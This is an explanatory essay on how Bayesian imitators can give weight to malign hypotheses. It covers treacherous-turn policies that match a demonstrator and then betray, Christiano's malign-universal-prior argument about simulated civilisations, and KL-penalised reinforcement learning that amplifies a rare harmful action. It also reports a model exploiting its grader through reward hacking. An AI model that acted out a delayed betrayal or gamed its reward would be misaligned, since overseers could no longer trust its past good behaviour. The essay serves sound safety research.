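# Malign Hypotheses Inside Posterior Distributions over Policies

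## How a learner weighs candidate policies, and why past data cannot expose a delayed betrayal

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the imitator, learns to act from a record of what a demonstrator, usually a human, did. The imitator then acts in the demonstrator's place. This is attractive for AI safety partly because a program that does what a trusted person would have done ought to be roughly as safe as that person, whereas a program that maximises a score can find harmful ways to score well.

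A policy is a rule that gives a probability for each possible action, given everything that has happened so far. A Bayesian imitator keeps a list of candidate policies, each with a weight, and raises or lowers the weights as it sees more of the demonstrator's actions. It has only the past record to learn from, and many policies fit any finite record. Some candidates could match the demonstrator at every step so far and then prescribe something disastrous at one critical step. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) credits the alignment researcher Paul Christiano with raising a version of this worry in 2016, that a learner's posterior might include hypotheses that explain the data and also encode hidden goals. How much weight such candidates can have is mostly a question of probability and program length, and much of it can be worked out without reference to any particular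 AI system.

### The Bayesian set-up

In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) set up the problem without most of the usual simplifications. At each time step, either the imitator or the demonstrator picks an action, and the world returns an observation. The history records every past action and observation, and who picked each action. Nothing ever resets, so there are no practice rounds, and a policy may depend on the whole history.

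A hypothesis is one candidate policy π. The imitator starts with a finite or countably infinite class of hypotheses and gives each a prior weight w(π) above zero, with all the weights summing to one. After a history h, the posterior weight is

w(π | h) ∝ w(π) × π(a₁ | h₁) × π(a₂ | h₂) × …

where a₁, a₂ and so on are the actions that the demonstrator chose, and h₁, h₂ are the histories just before them. The sign ∝ means "proportional to": one multiplies, then rescales so that the weights again sum to one. If one hypothesis gave the demonstrator's action a probability of 2/3 and another gave it 1/3, the first doubles its weight relative to the second. A hypothesis that gave the action probability zero drops out for good.

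Only the demonstrator's choices enter the product. When the imitator acts by itself, its action carries no information about what the demonstrator would have done, so the weights do not change. A disastrous action by the imitator therefore does not lower the weight of the hypothesis that led to it.

The rule does not specify the prior. A common theoretical choice favours simple hypotheses and measures simplicity by description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, which is the number of bits in the shortest program that computes a given object. A string of a million ones has a very short description, while a record of a million coin flips usually has none much shorter than itself. The universal prior, or Solomonoff prior, gives a program of n bits a weight of 2^−n, so each extra bit halves the weight. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, defends it as a way to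 keep every explanation under consideration while preferring the simpler ones. No program can compute description lengths in general, which is why Cohen and colleagues also offer a version restricted to programs that run in linear time.

Description length depends on the programming language. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, recall the standard reassurance that changing the language shifts description lengths, and therefore the number of prediction errors, by at most a constant. This is less reassuring when we compare two hypotheses. If a new language shortens one by 20 bits and leaves the other unchanged, their relative weight changes by a factor of about a million.

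### Why the ratio of weights stays fixed

The true hypothesis, T, is the one that equals the demonstrator's actual policy. A malign hypothesis, M, predicts the demonstrator correctly until a critical moment, called its treacherous turn, and then predicts a harmful action. This definition concerns only behaviour, so M might contain something like a scheming agent, or it might be an ordinary program with an extra line reading "at step 1000, do this instead".

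Divide the posterior weight of M by that of T. The rescaling cancels, which leaves

w(M | h) / w(T | h) = w(M) / w(T) × [M(a₁ | h₁) / T(a₁ | h₁)] × [M(a₂ | h₂) / T(a₂ | h₂)] × …

Before the turn, M and T give every action the same probability, so every bracket equals one. The ratio of their weights therefore stays exactly what it was in the prior, however many observations come before the turn. This holds even if the demonstrator is unpredictable. If T models the human as flipping a coin, M does too, and the brackets still equal one.

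If adding Δ bits to a hypothesis's program produces a variant that departs from it later, the variant starts with at least 2^-Δ of the original's weight and keeps that share for as long as their predictions agree. The proof of the main theorem in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) relies on this fact.

Suppose the true hypothesis has prior weight 2^-50 and a malign one, whose program is ten bits longer, has 2^-60. The imitator watches 999 steps, which both hypotheses predict identically, and by then every other hypothesis has dropped out. The ratio of malign to true weight is still 2^-10, or 1 to 1024, so after rescaling, the true hypothesis holds 1024/1025 of the weight and the malign one 1/1025. If the malign hypothesis first predicts a harmful action at step 1000, an imitator that averages over its hypotheses gives that action a probability of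 about 0.1%.

Meanwhile, the weight of the malign hypothesis has risen by a factor of about 2^50, from 2^-60 to nearly one in a thousand, entirely because the demonstrator behaved well. Evidence that raises the weight of the true hypothesis does the same, by the same factor, for every hypothesis that has so far matched it exactly.

Now suppose a thousand malign hypotheses, each of weight 2^-60, all start predicting the same harmful action at step 1000. Each has only 1/1024 the weight of the truth, but their combined weight is 1000/1024 that of the truth, so the averaged prediction gives the harmful action a probability of about 49%.

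*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that hypotheses with hidden agendas should fare badly for two reasons. Ten extra bits of "agentic instructions" cut the prior weight by a factor of 1024, and an elaborate agenda would need many more. Any such addition also risks worse predictions on real data. The second penalty does not affect a malign hypothesis as defined here, because it predicts the data exactly as well as the truth does until it turns. The first penalty is real, but it applies only in the prior, so further data never add to it. It also applies to each hypothesis separately. Suppose a malign program has to specify the step at which it turns, out of about a million steps. That takes 20 bits, but there are about a million such programs, one per step, so their total weight is the same as if specifying the step took no bits. The 20 bits do spread the danger over time.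 The paper acknowledges that the threat needs more research.

The weight on delayed departures is spread unevenly over time, though. Hutter's 2007 paper shows that after a run of n identical symbols, a universal learner gives a sudden change at the next step a probability of roughly 2^-K(n), where K(n) is the description length of the number n. For most n this is at most about 1/n, but it is much higher when n is easy to describe. In Hutter's example, the learner assigns a higher probability to doom on day 2^20 than on a comparable random day. A program that departs at an easily described moment is short, so the weight on delayed departures should be concentrated at such moments.

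### Three ways to act on a posterior

So far the imitator has predicted using the Bayes mixture. The mixture's probability for each action is the average of the probabilities that all the hypotheses give it, weighted by each hypothesis's posterior probability.

A second option is to draw one hypothesis at random, with probabilities equal to the posterior weights, and act on it. This gives exactly the same action probabilities as the mixture if the learner draws again at every step, but not if it draws once and keeps the result. Suppose the thousand malign hypotheses from before each predict one harmful action, at a different step for each, over the next thousand steps, and the demonstrator provides no new data. The mixture then has a 1/2024 chance (about 0.05%) of acting harmfully at each step, and roughly a 39% chance of doing so at least once. An imitator that draws once has a 49% chance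 of picking a malign hypothesis, and if it does, it is certain to take the harmful action.

The third option, MAP prediction (for "maximum a posteriori"), uses only the hypothesis with the highest posterior weight. It is all or nothing:

| Malign hypotheses, with the true hypothesis at 2^-50 | Harmful action under the mixture | Harmful action under MAP |
|---|---|---|
| One at 2^-60 | 0.1% | 0% |
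| A thousand at 2^-60, turning together | 49% | 0% |
| One at 2^-49 | 67% | 100% |

In the last row, the malign program is one bit shorter than the true one, so MAP selects it and follows it through 999 harmless steps and then through the betrayal.

MAP matters because it looks more like what people do with neural networks. Poland and Hutter, in *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction* (2004), point out that training a network with a complexity penalty and then predicting with that network alone amounts to an approximate search for the MAP hypothesis. (MDL, or "minimum description length", is the same idea expressed in bits.) Christiano made a similar observation in a 2021 discussion of Michael Cohen's post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, and added that efficient algorithms will probably run one hypothesis most of the time. The likeness is loose, though, and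 another participant in that discussion thought that most of the danger lies in the ways gradient descent, the usual training method, departs from Bayesian updating.

### What the classical error bounds promise

Learning theory gives good error bounds for Bayesian prediction, but they don't help expose a delayed betrayal. If the true hypothesis has prior weight w, the bound on the Bayesian mixture's errors grows only with the logarithm of 1/w. The corresponding bound for MAP grows in proportion to 1/w.

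*Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation* (Hutter, 2009) gives a short proof of the mixture's bound for deterministic hypotheses, which name one action at each step. Let W be the total prior weight of the hypotheses that the data have not yet contradicted, so that W starts at 1. At each step the learner predicts whatever the weighted majority predicts, and then sees the right answer. If the prediction was wrong, the hypotheses behind it held at least half of W, and all of them drop out. Each error therefore at least halves W, and after E errors W is at most 2^-E. The true hypothesis never drops out, so W never falls below that hypothesis's prior weight, w. Hence w ≤ 2^-E, and E is at most log₂(1/w). If the true hypothesis has weight 2^-50, the learner makes at most 50 errors, however long it runs.

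If the learner samples its predictions from the mixture instead of following the majority, the expected number of errors is at most ln(1/w), or about 35 in the example. When the mixture gives the right answer probability p, the chance of an error at that step is 1 − p, which is at most −ln p. These logarithmic terms add up to −ln of the probability the mixture gave to the whole true sequence, and that probability is at least w. For probabilistic hypotheses, a similar bound holds for the summed squared gap between the mixture's probabilities and the true ones.

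MAP follows the single hypothesis with the most weight rather than a majority, so each error may eliminate only that hypothesis. If the truth ranks m-th by weight, MAP can make up to m − 1 errors before reaching it. If the truth has weight w, up to 1/w hypotheses can weigh at least as much, so with w = 2^-50 the ceiling is about 10^15 errors.

In Poland and Hutter's example of this worst case, the true sequence is all ones. Each of the N − 1 rival hypotheses predicts ones up to its own step and zeros from then on, and all N hypotheses start with equal weight. At each of the first N − 1 steps, one rival is about to turn, and it ties with the truth for the top position. With N = 1000, the version of MAP that Poland and Hutter analyse splits its prediction evenly at each of those 999 steps, for about 500 expected errors. A tie-break that always went against the truth would produce 999 errors.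 The mixture gives the rival about to turn a probability of only 1/1000 at first, then 1/999, then 1/998, and so on, for a total of about 6.5 expected errors. In the 2021 discussion, Cohen called the one-rival-per-step pattern preposterous as a picture of early learning, when a single observation refutes a large share of the hypotheses. The pattern is more plausible after long training, when the surviving hypotheses all predict well and differ only in when they stop doing so.

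A bound on the number of errors treats all errors alike and does not restrict when they occur, and a malign hypothesis needs only one. The guarantee of at most 50 errors still holds if the fiftieth is catastrophic, and no number of flawless predictions beforehand shows that all 50 errors have already occurred. Hutter wrote in 2007 that after a fixed number of observations the total bounds "give no guarantee on the next instance". The bounds can also be uninformative over a limited period. Leike and Hutter note that if the shortest program for a sequence is longer than m bits, nothing rules out an error at every one of the first m steps.

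Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, argue that nearly all of learning theory assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that no single mistake is too harmful. The usual objective is a good sum or average of payoffs. They instead treat each payoff as the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step and multiply the payoffs. An agent that scores 1 on 999 steps and 0 on one step has an average of 0.999 but a product of 0.

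Christiano's *low stakes alignment* (2021) describes the setting where good average performance is enough. Let ρ be the most that any one decision can change the total outcome, k the delay before retraining takes new data into account, and T the number of decisions. The goal is to come within a constant multiple of ρ × k × √T of what an aligned system would achieve. This goal is meaningful only while ρ × k is small compared with everything at stake. If one decision can lose everything, a system can make that decision and still meet the goal.

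Another approach is to bound the probability of the harmful action directly. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) proves a bound of this type for learners that model their environment rather than a demonstrator. At each step, the learner assigns some probability to an event happening next. If the event never happens in the true environment, the expected sum of these probabilities over all time is at most ln(1/w), so the learner cannot keep expecting the event forever. But with w = 2^-50 the bound is again about 35, and a bound on a sum of probabilities guarantees little about safety unless it is well below one.

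### Realizability and the malign-to-true ratio

All of these bounds assume that w is above zero, which requires the true hypothesis to be among those considered. This assumption is called realizability. Cohen and colleagues assume that the demonstrator's policy belongs to a known countable class, and almost nothing else about the demonstrator. Without realizability, 1/w is infinite, so the bounds no longer limit anything. There is also no true hypothesis to compare the others with. Every hypothesis considered is wrong somewhere, and a malign one may be the best predictor available.

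Assuming that the correct model has positive prior weight is less demanding for imitation than for learning about the world at large because, as Cohen observes in the post, the imitator can be bigger than the demonstrator it models. That weight can still be extremely small. Christiano guessed that the prior probability of a correct model of a human is below 2^(-10^14), in which case even the logarithmic bound would allow a hundred trillion errors.

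Cohen answered that the relevant quantity late in training is the malign-to-true ratio, which is the total weight of malign hypotheses divided by the weight of the true hypothesis, rather than the prior weight of the truth. Ordinary data quickly rule out ordinary wrong hypotheses but cannot rule out those that agree with the truth on those data, so the weight of the truth comes to depend on how it compares with the hypotheses that remain. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher in the discussion, wrote ε for an upper bound on the total malign weight and δ for a lower bound on the weight of the true hypothesis.

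The ratio ε/δ can bound the risk of harm, which error counts cannot do. A malign hypothesis M that has so far agreed with the truth has a posterior weight of at most w(M)/δ. If each malign hypothesis makes only one harmful prediction, summing over all of them shows that the probability of a mixture imitator ever taking a harmful action because of them is at most ε/δ. If a hypothesis repeats its harmful prediction, the risk accumulates until the demonstrator next acts and refutes it. A ratio of one in a million would be reassuring, but a ratio above one guarantees nothing, and the imitator then needs a further defence, such as acting only when the leading hypotheses agree.

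Nobody knows the ratio, and informed guesses are very far apart. Christiano gave significant probability to its being 2^100 or more. He argued that, for models a trillion bits long, it would not be surprising if the intended model took a hundred bits more to specify than an effective treacherous one. Cohen's best guess was that the treacherous model would be longer. It has to compute what the demonstrator would do and then also decide when to depart, so the part that computes the truth should be shorter than the whole. Christiano replied in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* that a part can be longer than the whole. A short program may run a search or a simulation that outputs a long program, and that output may be the model of the human. Cohen's argument is sound for malign hypotheses made by adding code to a correct model of the demonstrator. It fails if the shortest program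 that reproduces the demonstrator's behaviour works by running something else that has its own reasons to predict the demonstrator well. The oldest proposed example is a simulated civilisation.

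## A first case: simulated civilisations that predict a human in order to gain influence

A short program can simulate a world containing intelligent beings, and those beings may have their own reasons to predict a human correctly. Paul Christiano built an argument on this possibility in a 2016 post about prediction in general, *What does the universal prior actually look like?* Cohen and Hutter restate the argument for an imitator and reject it in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025). They call it the Cartesian demon argument, after Descartes's worry that an intelligent demon might have staged everything he had ever observed. They note that Christiano thinks the argument is possibly, rather than probably, correct for the AI systems that people will end up building.

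### From a short program to a false prediction

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Mark Xu, 2020) uses the example of a learner that has to predict what a particular person types next. One candidate program simulates the person and the room. Another simulates the Earth, and a third simulates the whole universe from its beginning. The universal prior ignores running time, and the universe's starting conditions are probably much simpler than the Earth's, so the third program may well be the shortest. It still has to specify where in the universe the typing happens, which takes many bits. Xu's fourth candidate simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants simulate ours, and prints what the person types in their simulation.

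Christiano's argument explains why such inhabitants might exist and what they might do:

1. Very simple rules can produce a rich world. If the program runs for long enough, beings with goals may evolve there and gradually take control of most of it.
2. The program also needs an output channel, which is a rule for reading a string out of the simulated world. It might report the state of one location at regular intervals.
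3. The beings work out their own physics and see that it is simple. They infer that a program containing them has noticeable weight in the universal prior, so anyone who relies on that prior is partly relying on them. They guess which output channels are simplest and take control of those places.
4. They consider important decisions that people elsewhere make with the help of the universal prior. They pick one at random, simulate the circumstances, and write out the data that the decision-maker is trying to predict. For an imitator, the data are the demonstrator's actions.
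5. Most picks match nobody's data, and the imitator discards those programs. Where the beings happened to pick our demonstrator, the program predicts every action correctly and gains weight as fast as the truth does.
6. At a critical moment, the beings write a false action. In Cohen and Hutter's version, the imitator takes it, and it leads to the construction of an AI that serves the beings.

The beings decide on the betrayal themselves, so the program doesn't have to specify it and needs extra length only to select a world whose inhabitants make that decision. This is Xu's answer to the objection, which Cohen also raised, that a treacherous program must be longer than an honest one. His analogy is an invented programming language in which the programmer has to type every letter ten times. The shortest way to write almost any long program in it is to call a built-in command that runs ordinary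 Python and write the rest in Python. If the invented language had a safety feature that Python lacks, nearly all of its short programs would bypass that feature.

Xu also estimates how long a program with such beings in it would be. His model is Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many live neighbours they have. Programmers who compete to write the shortest code have fitted it into 6 bytes. Xu allows 8 more for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 for the output channel. The total is 16 bytes, with 10 to 1000 as his reasonable range. The 8 bytes are the least certain figure, since one of his reference points is a ten-cell pattern that grows forever, which is far simpler behaviour than evolving intelligent life.

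He then compares this total with the data an important decision-maker would have, which he puts at a million bytes or more. The total looks tiny by comparison, but that doesn't show that the beings have an advantage, because every surviving hypothesis has to account for the same data. They have an advantage only if a hypothesis that simulates them accounts for the data in fewer bits than one that predicts the data directly.

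### What each explanation costs in bits

The direct explanation of the demonstrator's actions has to specify the physics of our world and then the place where the actions appear. Christiano thought that specifying the place would take a long description, because a keyboard or a camera has no special role in physics and a program has to single it out from everything else in the universe. He concluded that a shorter explanation might exist.

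The civilisation explanation has to specify the beings' physics, the output channel, and which world and stream of data the beings imitate. It also has to pick out civilisations that attempt any of this, which adds about ten bits to its length if one in a thousand would try.

Cohen and Hutter argue that the bits needed to specify the demonstrator's location don't favour the explanation involving simulated beings, because the beings must also pick our world, and the right place in it, from everything they could have imitated. The less likely they are to pick the demonstrator, the more bits that explanation needs. On this view, it needs as many bits for location as the true explanation does, so those bits cancel when the two are compared.

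It does not cancel completely. Cole Wyeth once rejected Christiano's argument on roughly these grounds, and *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) explains why he no longer does. The beings want to influence decision-makers, so they never consider imitating the inside of a star or a random dust cloud. The direct explanation needs extra information to exclude all such places. Participants in the debate call the beings' advantage the anthropic update.

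Xu gives rough estimates for two of the ways the beings save bits. Perhaps one decision in a thousand is important enough to be worth influencing, which saves 10 bits. Perhaps one user of the universal prior in a million, or in a billion, writes programs in a language that gives the beings' own universe an especially short description, and ignoring everyone else saves another 20 to 30 bits. Standardising on a neutral language would help, but Leike and Hutter describe the choice of language as a long-open question with no answer in sight.

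In a comment that Wyeth quotes, Wei Dai compares the two programs in a case where the beings' universe has the same physics as ours, P, but may have different starting conditions. Write K(x | y) for the description length of x given y. The lengths are then

our world: K(P) + K(our starting conditions | P) + K(pointer to our planet | …)

a simulation: K(P) + K(their starting conditions | P) + K(pointer to the simulation | …)

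The second line omits the beings' technology and plans because they develop from the starting conditions. Wei Dai argued that the two lengths are about equal, so if a civilisation ran a trillion simulations of our planet, the simulations would far outweigh the original. Extra copies raise the chance that a pointer lands on a simulation. But the weights of all the pointers into one universe add up to at most one, so extra copies cannot raise the total above the weight of the beings' universe.

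### A shorter explanation without the beings

Cohen and Hutter have a better reply, that an explanation can get the same saving on location without the beings. If the beings sample from some distribution over "important and exploitable worlds", then some program samples from that distribution directly. This program, which one might call the importance explanation, contains nobody who could decide on a treacherous turn. Cohen and Hutter think it is much simpler than an explanation that adds beings to do the sampling.

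The dispute is then over whether it takes fewer bits to define "important to influence" or to specify beings who would act on that idea. In an earlier exchange with Christiano, Cohen gave point estimates of 18 bits for a universe in which beings emerge, 18 for an output that begins only after they have emerged, 40 for them to guess the output channel correctly, 15 for them to decide to imitate important data, and 5 for them to decide to make a treacherous turn. The total is 96 bits, compared with 30 for a program that selects important data directly.

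The table combines these estimates with made-up figures for the rest: 200 bits for our physics, 300 to locate the demonstrator among all possible streams of data, and 40 to locate the demonstrator among the important ones.

| Bits needed for | Direct explanation | Importance explanation | Civilisation explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Our world's physics | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Restricting the search to important data | 0 | 30 | 96 |
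| Which stream of data | 300 | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 500 | 270 | 336 |

The direct and importance explanations are different programs for the same policy, the demonstrator's own, so both add to the weight of the true hypothesis. The malign-to-true ratio is therefore about 2^-66, which is negligible. This ratio depends only on the 96 and the 30, because the made-up figures cancel out. Without the importance explanation, the ratio would be 2^164, and the imitator would follow the beings with near certainty.

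Those two numbers are uncertain. Cohen's 50% range for directly selecting important data was 18 to 100 bits, and his range for guessing the output channel alone was 18 to 150 bits. Later in the exchange, he lowered the channel estimate from 40 to 25 bits, which would reduce the gap to 51 bits.

Cohen's 5 bits for turning mean that only one in 32 of the civilisations that try to shape their output would ever betray the predictor. Cohen supposed that the others would believe they were in a simulation that ends at the first wrong output, and so would keep predicting accurately to survive. An honest civilisation computes the demonstrator's policy too, so its weight belongs to the true hypothesis. On Cohen's figure, the malign-to-true ratio would be about 1/31 even if simulated civilisations dominated the posterior completely. That is still an unacceptable risk if the action is catastrophic, though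 catastrophe would be far from certain. Christiano expected most civilisations to have an agenda and to distort their predictions eventually, which would remove most of this protection.

Cohen and Hutter also doubt that intelligent beings would bother, because the scheme is impractical and its benefit is very abstract. The beings would have to be untroubled by its futility, by the resources it consumed, and by never being able to check whether it had worked. In his exchange with Cohen, Christiano answered that a half-hearted attempt is enough. If a civilisation tries with a probability of 1%, the beings' explanation loses less than 7 bits. If that explanation starts with a thousand times the weight of the intended one, it has 99.9% of the posterior between the two, and halving its weight still leaves it 99.8%. This argument works only if the beings' explanation starts with much more weight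 than the intended one, which is disputed.

### Whether the beings select better than a program can

Christiano accepted Cohen's proposed test. He agreed that if a program needs fewer bits to sample important predictions than to specify the beings, the beings are no cause for concern, except perhaps in a near tie. But he expected specifying the beings to take fewer bits, for three main reasons.

A program that selects data by importance has to specify what it means for someone to rely on a particular prior, which requires describing that prior. Christiano thought that this would usually take far more bits than specifying a universe with life in it. In a simple programming language, even a basic interpreter for that language is longer than the simplest rich universe. Cohen replied that evolved beings face similar overhead. Advanced beings live only in universes that can support general computation,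 and he saw no reason why simple worlds should produce living things more readily than simple computations. Both admitted to relying on intuition.

The beings might also find a better prior than the imitator's. The universal prior depends on an arbitrary choice of language, and a civilisation with a billion years to think might find a more sensible way to weight possible worlds that gives ours more weight. Simulated scholars would do this work, so the program would be no longer. Cohen answered that the importance explanation could use the better prior too. This is convincing if the better prior has a short description. But if finding it takes a very long inquiry, the importance explanation has to include that inquiry, which makes it more like the civilisation explanation.

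Finally, the beings can choose where to put their message. A program that looks for signals benefits from the beings' hard work to make theirs easy to find, while one that looks for important predictors has to recognise them in whatever form they take. Christiano considered it extremely likely that signals took fewer bits to specify than important predictors. Cohen tentatively put the two within about 8 to 15 bits of each other, partly because the program would still have to select which of several signals to rely on and turn it into a string of bits.

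A disagreement of 15 bits changes the malign-to-true ratio by a factor of about 30,000. Nobody in the exchange did the calculation for an actual programming language, and it may be infeasible because it would require finding the shortest program that evolves beings of this kind.

### Whether the beings could know enough

The beings cannot see the output channel. Cohen argued that for every program that writes a 1 in some circumstance, there is an equally short program that writes a 0, and nothing inside the simulated world distinguishes them. Christiano replied that wrong guesses do the beings little harm, because the imitator discards the programs that print garbage as a result. Their influence depends on the total weight of the programs in which they guessed right, and they can write one message in many places at once, such as star-sized clumps of matter or a quadrillion cameras. He suggested,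 purely for illustration, that one output rule in 2^1000 might read a particular camera on Earth, while one in 2^600 might read the most energetic events in the universe, which an advanced civilisation could control. Cohen objected that this leaves out half of the calculation, because the beings must also pick that camera as the thing to imitate.

*Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (2024), by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, raises a different difficulty. No program can compute the universal prior, so beings who live inside a program cannot compute it or simulate anyone who uses it. At best they can study people who use some computable substitute, which creates two problems.

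One problem is that the beings would learn what to write too late. Suppose they simulate a world where someone runs such a substitute. One of the programs it runs contains the beings, so their simulation eventually contains a copy of themselves, running far more slowly than they do. By the time the simulation reaches the moment when someone reads their output, they have long since written it. The other problem is that people who build a predictor for practical use want answers soon, so they will favour fast programs. A program that has to run a whole universe before it prints anything is extremely slow. So although the beings could influence the universal prior, they could not understand it well enough to do so usefully, and the methods they could understand would give them no weight.

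A commenter on the post argued that rough understanding is often enough. An expert on a panel of ten advising a government can guess how the government decides whom to trust, and act to win that trust, without building a copy of the government and its ten experts. In the same way, the beings might reason about a predictor in general terms instead of running it. nostalgebraist answered that a small approximation error can have a large effect. In some physical problems, such as modelling the thin layer of air next to an aircraft's wing, leaving out a tiny term gives a qualitatively wrong answer, and the same may be true of systems that contain models of themselves.

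In the case of an imitator, the beings' task is somewhat easier than this objection suggests. They have to reproduce a human's actions, which Christiano's argument already assumes a program can do. Beyond that, they need only a rough idea of when someone would let an imitator take an important action. The practical half of the objection is harder to answer, because no actual imitator will run long enough to simulate the evolution of a universe.

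Wyeth lists further conditions that the beings must meet. Life has to evolve in their universe instead of being written into the program, because a program that could specify intelligence directly could use that specification to point to the demonstrator. It has to evolve fairly early, since a late moment can take many bits to specify, although Xu notes that some enormous numbers have short descriptions. The beings need a great deal of computing power, and they have to care about universes they will never observe. They may also have to coordinate with rival civilisations that want different false predictions. Xu suggests that each of a hundred equally weighted rivals should act with a probability of 1%, so that they do not cancel one another out. Wyeth guesses that the universal prior is probably not malign in practice, though he no longer thinks the argument is obviously flawed.

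A commenter on Wyeth's post proposed replacing the uncomputable prior with equal weights on all programs of exactly N bits, each stopped after T steps. Simple predictors still get more weight, because there are more ways to pad a short program to N bits than a long one. This learner is computable, and its total error exceeds that of any predictor within these length and time limits by at most about that predictor's description length. The commenter thought this learner behaves sanely and used it as a mental model of advanced AI.

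With a realistic T, the limit would exclude nearly every program that simulates a universe, including ours, ruling out both the civilisation explanation and the direct physical one. (Priors that penalise programs for running time, instead of stopping them, are a separate proposal.) A second commenter pointed out that a brute-force search over fast programs could find another general-purpose learner in their place, one with a better prior than the original and possibly with goals. The first commenter thought this unlikely, because the shortest way to specify a predictor is almost never a learner that has to discover it. The second replied that even a moderately complex world can take more bits to describe than many kinds of learner. A program with goals could also stay well within the error bound and still choose when to be wrong. The second commenter offered perhaps $400 for a convincing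 explanation of why such bounds rule this out.

Others also doubt that the universal prior is essential. David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, holds that a more general argument can replace the part about Solomonoff induction. Vanessa Kosoy, in a review posted below Xu's essay, lists three conditions that she thinks are sufficient: a preference for simple explanations, hypotheses that refer directly to the learner's own observations and actions, and enough reasoning power to work out what kinds of civilisation simple universes tend to produce. A fast learner could meet all three, since it could reason about the civilisations without simulating them. That reasoning would take up program length and time, and nobody in the discussion estimated how much.

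### Whether a heavy malign hypothesis would mean that we are in a simulation

If the imitator did give most of its weight to simulated civilisations, one might argue that this weighting is correct. If the universal prior is a good formal version of Occam's razor, then we too should believe that we are living in a simulation whose owners may intervene. Cohen and Hutter use this as a reason to reject Christiano's argument. They argue that if the civilisation explanation were simpler than the importance explanation, we ought to believe that something like Descartes's demon has been feeding us our observations all our lives. Wyeth used to reason similarly, but he partly changed his mind after conversations with Kosoy and other researchers.

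Kosoy's review of Xu's essay uses a story to help show what is wrong with the inference. Someone wakes with no memories in a chalk circle, and seven wizards explain that they have summoned a being of godlike intelligence to save their world. Nothing about the laws of that world suggests a simulation. But the newcomer wonders why they are the summoned being rather than a milkmaid in a nearby village. A simulation would explain this very well, because simulators who wanted influence would concentrate on exactly this point of view. A milkmaid who reasoned the same way would find the idea much less convincing, since nobody has a motive to deceive her. So two careful reasoners in the same world would reach different conclusions about whether it is a simulation.

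The extra weight comes from the bits needed to connect a world to one particular stream of data. Wyeth explains that these bits distort the universal prior in particular because it does not assume that the predictor is part of the world and runs on a computer there. Under this prior, it is a remarkable coincidence that the data come from a computer on an inhabited planet and not from a dust cloud, and beings who target computers would explain it. We already know that anything making predictions about our world is part of it, so we should not give the hypothesis about these beings extra weight for explaining this.

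An engineer who switches to a programming language that favours the beings' universe raises the malign-to-true ratio but learns nothing about whether we live in a simulation. An imitator's posterior weights reflect which short programs reproduce a person's actions, and a program can do that without correctly describing where the person lives.

The inference does hold when there is independent evidence for the simulators. Kosoy gives the example of a theory that explained the exact strength of electromagnetism as the value that simulators prefer. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a more troubling case. People use a learner to predict what a human in a sealed room will say after a year of thought. Aliens have built many physical copies of the Earth, each with its own human in a sealed room, and they use tiny machines to change what those humans say.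 If most such rooms are on the aliens' planets, a learner that predicts the aliens' message is reasoning correctly about a typical room, but it gives the people on the original Earth a disastrous answer.

A commenter on that post agrees that a person who believed in such copies should take seriously the possibility of being one, but says they should still act as though they were on the original Earth if their choices there matter more. A planner with the right goals can reason this way, but an imitator only predicts, so it has no goals it could use to make this correction. If it tried to learn the right goals by watching a human, the aliens could corrupt its predictions about that human too.

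## A second case: a policy that changes after an event never seen before

AI developers often train a model to imitate human text and then give it a goal through reinforcement learning. In this second stage, the model, now usually called an agent, tries actions, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards whatever scored well. The reward only roughly represents what the designers want, and scoring well in a way that nobody intended is called reward hacking. As a precaution, developers commonly penalise the agent for behaving too differently from the original imitator.

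*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen et al., Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, 2025) proves that this precaution can fail when the imitator is Bayesian. The simulated civilisations in the previous case needed a large share of the posterior to do harm, but here a tiny share is enough because the agent searches for it.

### What the penalty does

The usual penalty is a KL divergence, which measures how far one policy is from another. For an agent π and a base policy ρ,

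KL(π‖ρ) = sum over actions a of π(a) × log[π(a) / ρ(a)]

This is the average, over the actions that π takes, of the logarithm of the ratio of π's probability for the action to ρ's. The unit is the nat with natural logarithms and the bit with base 2; one nat is about 1.44 bits. If π sometimes does something that ρ never does, the divergence is infinite. But π can leave out some of the actions that ρ takes with only a modest divergence.

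The agent maximises its expected reward minus β times the divergence, where β sets the penalty's strength. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) derives the best policy, which multiplies the base policy's probability for each output by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, uses the same formula to compare two outputs. Their relative probability changes by a factor of exp((difference in reward)/β), so a rare output with a high proxy reward can become a common one.

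The imitator from the first section gave a harmful action a probability of 1/1025. If the harmful action earns a reward of 1 and the ordinary action earns 0, then with β = 1 the harmful action's probability rises from 0.1% to about 0.3%. With β = 0.1, its odds grow by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, and its probability rises to 96%. If both actions earned the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities would not change. If the base policy had given the harmful action a probability of exactly zero, no reward could have raised it.

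A large β would keep the agent safe here but would also stop it from learning much. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that designers often fit the reward to samples from the starting policy, so the reward stays accurate only near that policy, but staying near it limits what the agent can learn. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports that a model trained without any penalty exploited its grader in 49.8% of cases under one of the prompts tested. A heavier KL penalty suppressed the hacking but also kept the model's accuracy within three points of the untrained model's.

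Some developers instead choose a target for the divergence and adjust β to reach it. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* describes how the first work to apply reinforcement learning from human feedback to language models did this. At each update, β rose by up to 2% if the divergence was above target and fell by up to 2% if it was below. We can then think of the target as a budget within which the agent gets as much reward as it can.

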